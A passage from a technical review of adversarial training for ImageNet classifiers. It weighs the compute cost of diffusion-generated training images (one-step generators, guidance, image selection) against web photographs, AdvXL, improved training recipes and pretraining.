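| 50 million, 256 pixels | 50 | 1,400 (H100) | 9.8 TB |
| 50 million, 256 pixels | 500 | 13,500 (H100) | 9.8 TB |

These figures leave out decoding and assume that the GPU runs the generator as efficiently as the classifier. Generation may well be more efficient, since it needs no data loading or backward passes, so the real times could be noticeably shorter.

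The number of evaluations at which generation costs as much as one training run does not depend on the speed of the GPU, only on the operation counts. For four million images and 100 epochs, it is:

$$K^\ast = \frac{13 \times 128\text{ million} \times 17.6\text{ billion}}{4\text{ million} \times 119\text{ billion}} \approx 62$$

Generation takes more compute than training when each image needs more than about 62 evaluations, and eight times as much at 500 evaluations. A pool of 13 million generated images, or about ten per real image, lowers the threshold to 19 evaluations, and a pool of 50 million lowers it to five. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, training takes more compute than generation even with 50 million images.

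Longer training raises the number of evaluations per image at which generation takes as much compute as training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes robust ImageNet versions of ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with three attack steps. Training ViT-B/16 for that long would take three times as much compute, so generating four million images would take less compute than training if each image used no more than about 185 evaluations.

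Researchers can also use the same pool for many runs. Huang and colleagues' main ImageNet results with generated images cover two classifiers, each trained three times with representation alignment and three times without, for a total of 12 runs. If all 12 shared one pool, even the 500-evaluation pool would add only about 90 GPU-hours per run, less than the training takes. Generation is also easy to divide between GPUs because the images do not depend on one another.

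Disk space is a smaller problem. JPEG compression, which ImageNet's own photographs use, would make the files several times smaller. Another option is to store the generator's compressed grids instead of the images. At two bytes per number, a LightningDiT grid takes a twelfth of the space of the uncompressed image. Four million grids would fit in 66 GB, but the decoder would have to run every time the classifier trains on one. For representation alignment, Huang and colleagues suggest saving the diffusion model's features during generation, which would take more disk space but avoid computing them again in training.

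### Fewer sampling steps

Reducing the number of steps is the most direct way to save, but it can lower image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how this affects the best use of a training budget on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of different sizes on pools of different sizes and qualities, and modelled the loss on test images as:

$$L = \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B_q}{D^{\gamma}} + E_q$$

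$P$ is the number of weights in the classifier and $D$ is the number of training images. $A$, α and γ are fitted constants, while $B_q$ and $E_q$ depend on the generator's FID. $E_q$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large classifier and infinitely many images. It rises as image quality falls, so generating more images cannot fully make up for poor quality.

Image quality also affects how to divide a larger training budget between the size of the classifier and the size of the image pool. For a tenfold increase in budget, the results favour making the classifier about five times as large and the pool twice as large when the images come from five-step EDM (FID 35.54). With images from a better generator (FID 1.76), the best increases are 3.6 times for the classifier and 2.7 times for the pool.

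These budgets cover training but not image generation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network reached 73.71% after training on 300 million different generated images, which would take about 2,600 A100-hours to generate at Wang and colleagues' 20-step speed. Leaving out generation would matter more on ImageNet, where training on an image once takes about as much computing as two evaluations of the generator. If the generator needs 50 evaluations per image, a classifier would have to train on each image about 26 times before training used as much computing as generation. A plan that uses each generated image only once could therefore look efficient when only training is counted, but still require a great deal of computing overall.

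### One-step and few-step generators

A generator normally needs many steps because the direction from noise to image changes along the way, so a long step in the initial direction would miss the image. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce in one step what an existing generator, the teacher, does in several. In progressive distillation, one student step replaces two teacher steps. The student then becomes the next teacher, so each round halves the number of steps. Consistency models instead learn to map any point on the path directly to the image at its end. Training pushes neighbouring points on the same path to give the same image.

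MeanFlow, which Zhengyang Geng and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns to do this without a teacher. Let $v(x_t,t)$ be the velocity, the rate at which the image changes at time $t$, where $t = 1$ is pure noise and $t = 0$ is the finished image. The network learns the average velocity between two times $r$ and $t$:

$$u(x_t,r,t) = \frac{1}{t-r}\int_r^t v(x_s,s)\,ds$$

With the average over the whole path, one evaluation gives the image, $x_0 = x_1 - u(x_1,0,1)$. Computing the integral for every training example would be too slow. Multiplying both sides by $t - r$ and differentiating with respect to $t$ gives an equivalent condition without an integral:

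$$u = v - (t-r)\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

Training adjusts the network until its output satisfies this condition. MeanFlow can also build guidance into the training target, so generating a guided image still takes only one network evaluation.

On 256-pixel ImageNet, MeanFlow reached an FID of 3.43 with one network evaluation, and an improved version later in 2025 reached 1.72. LightningDiT's best FID is 1.35, but it needs many more evaluations. A two-step consistency model by Cheng Lu and Yang Song reached 1.48 at 64 pixels and 1.88 at 512 pixels.

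A one-step generator with a network the size of LightningDiT's would take about 27 H100-hours to generate 50 million images, not counting decoding, compared with 1,400 at 50 network evaluations per image. Generation time would then be no obstacle to ImageNet pools more than ten times as large as Huang and colleagues'.

How well such images work in robust training is still unknown. Gowal and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all used multi-step diffusion models for ImageNet, so it cannot be determined from their results. A good FID is encouraging but not sufficient evidence, because FID has been a poor guide when comparing different kinds of generator. A useful first test would be to train the same classifier on equally large pools of images from a one-step and a multi-step generator.

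### Contrastive guidance

Another approach is to make each image more useful, so that a smaller pool is enough. Ouyang and colleagues use the same two-class Gaussian model as Schmidt and colleagues, with class centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, but centre the generated classes at $c\mu$ and $-c\mu$. In their theorem, the number of generated images sufficient for a low robust error is proportional to $1/c$, so fewer images suffice when the generated classes are further apart.

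To apply this to real images, they change the noise prediction at each sampling step:

$$\tilde{n} = n_\theta(x_t,t) + \lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

Here ℓ is a contrastive loss, which is low when the features of $x_t$ are close to those of a partner image $x_p$ and far from those of other images in the batch. λ sets the strength of the guidance. The basic version pushes all other images away, including images of the same class. Another version accounts for the probability that two images share a class and focuses on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. Neither version requires retraining the generator, but the gradient adds computation at every step.

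They compared images with and without this guidance on CIFAR-10, using WRN-28-10 and three runs per setting:

| Generated images | DDIM sampler, without → with guidance | DDPM sampler, without → with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29% → 56.60% | 56.30% → 56.18% |
| 200,000 | 57.83% → 58.24% | 58.28% → 58.62% |
| 1 million | 59.85% → 59.99% | 59.03% → 59.74% |

The largest gain from guidance is 0.71 points, and one setting got slightly worse. With DDIM, 200,000 guided images are 0.41 points better than 200,000 ordinary ones, but a million ordinary images are 2.02 points better, so guidance does not make up for having a fifth as many images.

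Ouyang and colleagues also tested their method on 28-pixel handwritten digits from MNIST and on a dataset of traffic signs whose original photographs vary in size. On the traffic signs, ordinary diffusion images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%, and contrastive guidance added another 0.26 points. They did not test the method on TinyImageNet or ImageNet.

### Choosing images near the decision boundary

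Ghosh and colleagues look for images that a classifier finds hard to assign to one class. Small perturbations easily change the answer for such images, so they should teach a robust classifier more than typical ones. Their best selection method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the real images. The recipe they use already needs one to label the pool.
2. Compute each generated image's features just before the classifier's final layer.
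3. Group the features into clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest cluster centre.
4. Favour images that are almost equally far from their two nearest centres.
5. Mix in some images from further away, because training only on boundary images leads to overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the best mixture had 40% boundary images when they kept a fifth of the pool.

Selection still requires generating the whole pool first. To avoid this, they also fine-tuned the diffusion model to produce boundary images directly, by adding a penalty for the difference between the distances to the two nearest centres. These are their CIFAR-10 results with DDPM images, where total time includes generation, selection and training on one A100:

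| Generated images used | Method | Epochs | Robust accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
| 1 million | All images | 400 | 58.4% | 61.0 hours |
| 1 million | All images, stopped early | 100 | 55.9% | Not reported |
| 200,000 | Random selection | 100 | 54.2% | Not reported |
| 200,000 | Cluster-based selection | 100 | 57.2% | 19.1 hours |
| 200,000 | Fine-tuned generator | 100 | 57.4% | 15.7 hours |

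Cluster-based selection beats random selection by three points, but most of the time saved comes from training for 100 epochs instead of 400. A smaller pool does not make an epoch faster, because every epoch has 50,000 images regardless of the pool's size. Generating a million images took only 3.9 of the 61 hours.

On ImageNet, generation can take more compute than training. Fine-tuning the generator therefore looks more promising than selection, because keeping a fifth of the images means generating five for each one kept. Selection also saves less than it appears to. Ghosh and colleagues' reduced pool still has four synthetic images for every real one, slightly more than Huang and colleagues' full ImageNet pool. Their result suggests a way to get more from a pool of that size, but it gives no reason to expect that a fifth of it would be enough.

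Boundary images may also be riskier with 1,000 classes, because an image halfway between two similar dog breeds is more likely to have the wrong label than one halfway between a ship and a truck. Wang and colleagues' filter instead kept the images that a classifier recognised most confidently, while contrastive guidance is designed to move classes apart. The three approaches rest on different assumptions about which images are most useful, and no experiment has compared them on the same pool.

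Ghosh and colleagues tested generated images only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both at 32 pixels. They also applied cluster-based selection to chest X-rays, but the extra images were real. Selecting 10% of the extra X-rays this way gave 56% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for a random 10% and 58% for all of them. Guessing would score 50%, since the task had two classes of equal size.

### The synthetic score

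Sehwag and colleagues select the generated images with the lowest synthetic scores, which they compute with their robust discriminator:

$$s(x) = \min_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \sigma(x')$$

$B_\epsilon(x)$ contains every image within the perturbation budget of $x$, and σ is the discriminator's output, which is higher for images that look more synthetic. A low score means a small change can make the image pass as real.

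Finding the minimum requires an attack on each generated image, but this takes much less computation than generating the image. With a ResNet-18 discriminator at 224 pixels, a ten-step attack would take about 36 billion operations, less than a third of one LightningDiT evaluation. Most of the extra computation again goes into generating images that selection discards. Sehwag and colleagues found small gains over random selection on CIFAR-10, but these results do not establish whether the score would justify the extra computation at 64 or 256 pixels.

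## Real web images and pretraining as the alternative source of data

Researchers can use photographs from the web instead of generating more images. They can run adversarial training on the photographs directly, or take a network already pretrained on a large collection and run adversarial training on ImageNet alone. Training directly on web photographs set a record for robust accuracy on ImageNet in 2024, at 71.0%. Wu, Huang and colleagues slightly exceeded that record in 2025 with generated images, so neither source of data has a clear lead in the highest scores.

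### AdvXL

The 2024 record belongs to AdvXL, a training method that Zeyu Wang and others introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. (The "Wang and colleagues" of the EDM experiments are a different team, led by Zekai Wang.) AdvXL makes adversarial training cheap enough for a billion photographs by splitting it into two stages:

1. A long first stage uses small images and a weak attack. The default is 112 by 112 pixels and one PGD step.
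2. A short final stage uses 224-pixel images and three PGD steps.

Halving an image's width and height cuts a vision transformer's computation by about three quarters, because the image has a quarter as many patches. In a test with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, this lowered accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in the first stage made no difference to the final score. Without the final stage, accuracy under attack was only 39.3%.

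Web photographs come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL therefore uses the text encoder from a CLIP-style model, a network that turns a caption into a vector. The text encoder stays fixed, and the image classifier learns to produce a matching vector for the attacked photograph:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\Big)\Big]$$

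Here $u_i$ is the vector for photograph $i$ with perturbation $\delta_i$, $v_i$ is the vector for its caption, $n$ is the batch size, and τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the loss separates matches from mismatches. The attacker tries to make each photograph match the wrong caption in the batch. The network classifies an ImageNet photograph by comparing the photograph's vector with the vectors for the class names.

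The largest run trained ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with a billion weights, on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned photographs filtered from 12.8 billion candidates. The first stage processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, or about four passes through DataComp-1B. Two shorter stages followed, with 38.4 million images at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. The table compares AdvXL with the best earlier classifiers:

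| Classifier | Training images | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% | – | – |
| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 pixels | ImageNet | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-H/14, AdvXL | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The budgets are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1, where the ℓ1 budget limits the sum of all the changes. With colour values from 0 to 1, an ℓ1 budget of 75 is enough to change 25 pixels completely. AdvXL's training used only ℓ∞ attacks, so the large gains in the last two columns show that its robustness carried over to other attacks.

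About a third of the 11.4-point lead over Swin-L comes from higher clean accuracy. The 336-pixel stage probably contributed too, because ViT-H/14 scored 68.2% under 20-step PGD before that stage and 69.8% under the stronger AutoAttack after it.

Zeyu Wang reports 6.3 × 10²⁰ operations for training ViT-g/14, about 12 times as many as for Swin-L. Both totals match a count of forward passes alone, so including backward passes would roughly double them. Training on the same number of images at full resolution with the strong attack would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

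### How much of the gain comes from more photographs

AdvXL's best classifiers differ from earlier ones in size and length of training as well as data. Smaller runs separate these effects better. LAION-400M is another captioned web collection, and ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million photographs in 19,000 classes. Accuracy under attack is again for 20-step PGD:

| Classifier | Photographs added to ImageNet | Images processed in the first stage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
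|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

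The first two rows are the only ones where just the data changes. Using ten times as many photographs raised accuracy under attack by 1.4 points, less than the 3.26 and 4.94 points that Huang and colleagues gained from four million generated images. But nearly all the added photographs in ImageNet-21K show things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, while every generated image was meant to show one of those classes. The classifiers and attacks also differed between the studies.

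Most of the larger gains came with longer training, but the extra photographs still mattered, because longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing returns for ViT-L/16. Generated images play a similar role on CIFAR-10, where they make it worthwhile to train for thousands of epochs.

The benefit of a larger network also depended on the data. ViT-H/14 beat ViT-L/16 by 0.2 points with ImageNet, but by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. The ranking of designs changed too. The convolutional ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B/16 with ImageNet (54.2% against 52.5%), but ViT-L/16 beat ConvNeXt-L with LAION-400M (62.2% against 58.5%). An experiment with one small classifier could therefore underestimate the value of a large pool of real or generated images.

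### What better training achieves on ImageNet alone

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, improved robust accuracy by more than ten points without adding any images. They tested two small networks, ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-S, at ε = 4/255. They also replaced the first layer of each network, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers called a ConvStem. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above:

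| Training method | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | ViT-S | ViT-S with ConvStem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary ImageNet classifier | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The ordinary classifier was not robust, but it already had useful features, which made the early part of adversarial training easier. Starting from its weights also allowed heavy augmentation, such as blending images, pasting part of one into another and erasing random patches. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed.

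For ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem, better initialization added 4.6 points and heavy augmentation another 5.3. Huang and colleagues' largest gain from generated images is about as big as the gain from one such change to the training method. Scaling test images to 256 pixels instead of 224 raised a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem from 56.1% to 57.3% with no further training, a larger gain than Gowal and colleagues' 0.86 points.

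The ConvStem had little effect on ConvNeXt-T's ℓ∞ robustness but raised its ℓ2 robustness from 38.0% to 48.4% in 300-epoch training runs. Researchers who want robustness to several kinds of attack may gain more from an architectural change like this than from extra images.

Singh and colleagues reached 54.34% with the larger ConvNeXt-B, without a ConvStem, after 50 epochs on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues report the same figure for their ConvNeXt-B with DINOv3 pretraining and generated images. Heavy augmentation and generated images both make the training set more varied, so their gains may overlap.

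### The RobustBench leaders

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, list the ImageNet classifiers that users can download, ranked by robust accuracy at 4/255. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, gives 31 March 2025 as the date of the last update to the code repository that contains the list. These were the top five:

| Entry | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
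|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIR | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| Liu and others, 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| MeanSparse | Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| MixedNUTS | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| Liu and others, 2023 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |

The first two entries differ by six of the 5,000 test images. The list omits AdvXL and Wu, Huang and colleagues' result with generated images, both of which score more than 11 points higher than the top entry. The full leaderboard includes some classifiers that users cannot download. The list is also well over a year old, so it is a poor guide to today's best score.

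The list does not record training data, but AdvXL's comparison shows that both of Liu's classifiers were trained only on ImageNet. MeanSparse and MixedNUTS modify or combine existing classifiers without further training. On CIFAR-10, the top five entries all rely on diffusion-generated images. ImageNet researchers had mostly improved networks and training methods instead, so the classifiers near the top are useful baselines for measuring the effect of extra data.

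### Robustness from ordinary pretraining

Many vision models have trained on billions of photographs without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) examined whether training on so many images makes models harder to fool. It tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on ImageNet's classes with six kinds of altered image, including colour changes, semi-transparent geometric patterns, blur and noise, and artistic versions of the same objects.

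They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. For a model trained on $N$ images, the best fit was:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase in data goes with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues included the number of weights, $P$, the effect of data almost disappeared:

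$$\mathrm{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} N - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

As the training set grows from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first formula predicts a fall of 13.5 points and the second a fall of only 2.0. The 36 models also differ in design, training method and data quality, so neither formula isolates the effect of adding images. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many.

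These results do not measure robustness under AutoAttack, because the attacks were black-box (the attacker had no access to the network's weights or gradients) and the changes were often easy to see. ResNet-50 lost nearly half of its correct answers in this study, while Croce and colleagues list an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary pretraining can provide a good starting point, but a classifier still needs adversarial training to resist small, carefully computed perturbations.

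### When a classifier uses both sources

Huang and colleagues combined the two sources of data by starting their classifiers from DINOv3 and then training them on ImageNet and generated images. LightningDiT's autoencoder also brought in a little outside data through its pretrained vision model. Comparing the runs with and without generated images is still useful because both started from DINOv3, but it does not show what a classifier could achieve with ImageNet's photographs alone.

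It is also unclear how much DINOv3's outside photographs helped. Starting from DINOv3 instead of random weights raised ViT-B/16's robust accuracy by 6.82 points. Singh and colleagues gained 7.3 points for ViT-S by starting from a network trained only on ImageNet, and pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave no further benefit. Much of the gain from DINOv3 may therefore come from starting with good features of any kind.

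Longer training can also make up for starting from random weights. Singh and colleagues cite a ViT-B/16 that reached 53.50% after 300 epochs on ImageNet, and AdvXL's comparison lists it as having no pretrained weights. That is only 1.4 points below Huang and colleagues' ViT-B/16, which started from DINOv3 weights and trained for 100 epochs with generated images.

Pretraining could make generated images less useful, because the network has already trained on varied images of classes such as goldfish. It could also make them more useful, because the network may overfit ImageNet's photographs sooner.

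### Real and generated images in equal numbers

A fair comparison would train the same classifier three times:

1. On ImageNet alone.
2. On ImageNet plus a pool of generated images, from a generator trained only on ImageNet.
3. On ImageNet plus the same number of new photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

All three runs would need the same starting weights, augmentation, attack and number of images processed. The second and third would also need the same proportion of original ImageNet photographs in each batch. The starting weights and the generator's autoencoder should be trained only on ImageNet, or outside photographs would influence every run. The researchers would have to remove copies of test images from the new photographs, since ImageNet's photographs also came from the web.

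Neither AdvXL nor Huang and colleagues made this comparison, but CIFAR-10 results from separate teams allow a rough version of it. The usual set of extra real images has about 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, and Croce and colleagues list a WRN-28-10 trained with extra real data at 62.76%. Wang and colleagues reached the same figure with 500,000 EDM images. The training methods differed, but generated images do not seem to have been much worse than real ones.

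Azizi and colleagues found that, with ordinary (non-adversarial) training on ImageNet, classifiers trained on real photographs were 3.85 points more accurate than those trained on the best generated images. Because the generated images replaced the photographs, this gap may overstate the disadvantage of generated images as a supplement.

Using LightningDiT to generate 1.3 billion images, enough to match DataComp-1B, would take about five times as much computation as AdvXL's entire training run, including backward passes, at 50 network evaluations per image. A one-step generator the size of LightningDiT would take about a tenth as much computation as that run, but its images would have to be good enough to train on.

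### What new photographs can add

Information theory gives the best argument for real photographs. Let $D$ be the unknown distribution of images and labels, $S$ the ImageNet training set, $G$ a pool from a generator trained only on $S$, and $R$ a set of new photographs. The pool depends only on $S$ and random noise, so it cannot add information about $D$, while new photographs can:

$$I(D;\,S,G) = I(D;\,S) \qquad\qquad I(D;\,S,R) \ge I(D;\,S)$$

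$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one variable from another. If ImageNet has no photograph of a goldfish from behind, the generator can only extrapolate that view from other fish, while a web collection may contain thousands of real examples.

But a classifier does not extract all the information in its training set. Robust overfitting is a clear sign of this, and generated images reduce that overfitting on CIFAR-10 without adding information. A generator can turn what it learned about ImageNet into many new examples, and a classifier may learn more easily from these than from repeated passes over the same photographs.

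Generated images also have practical advantages over web photographs. Nobody has to collect them, they come with labels, and researchers can generate the same number for every class. Web photographs need filtering, their captions can be vague or wrong, and they may differ systematically from the test set.

Which source is better therefore depends partly on how many suitable images exist. The web has plenty of pictures of ImageNet's classes, which are mostly common animals and objects. In a field such as medical imaging, where new images are scarce and private, there may be no equivalent of DataComp-1B.
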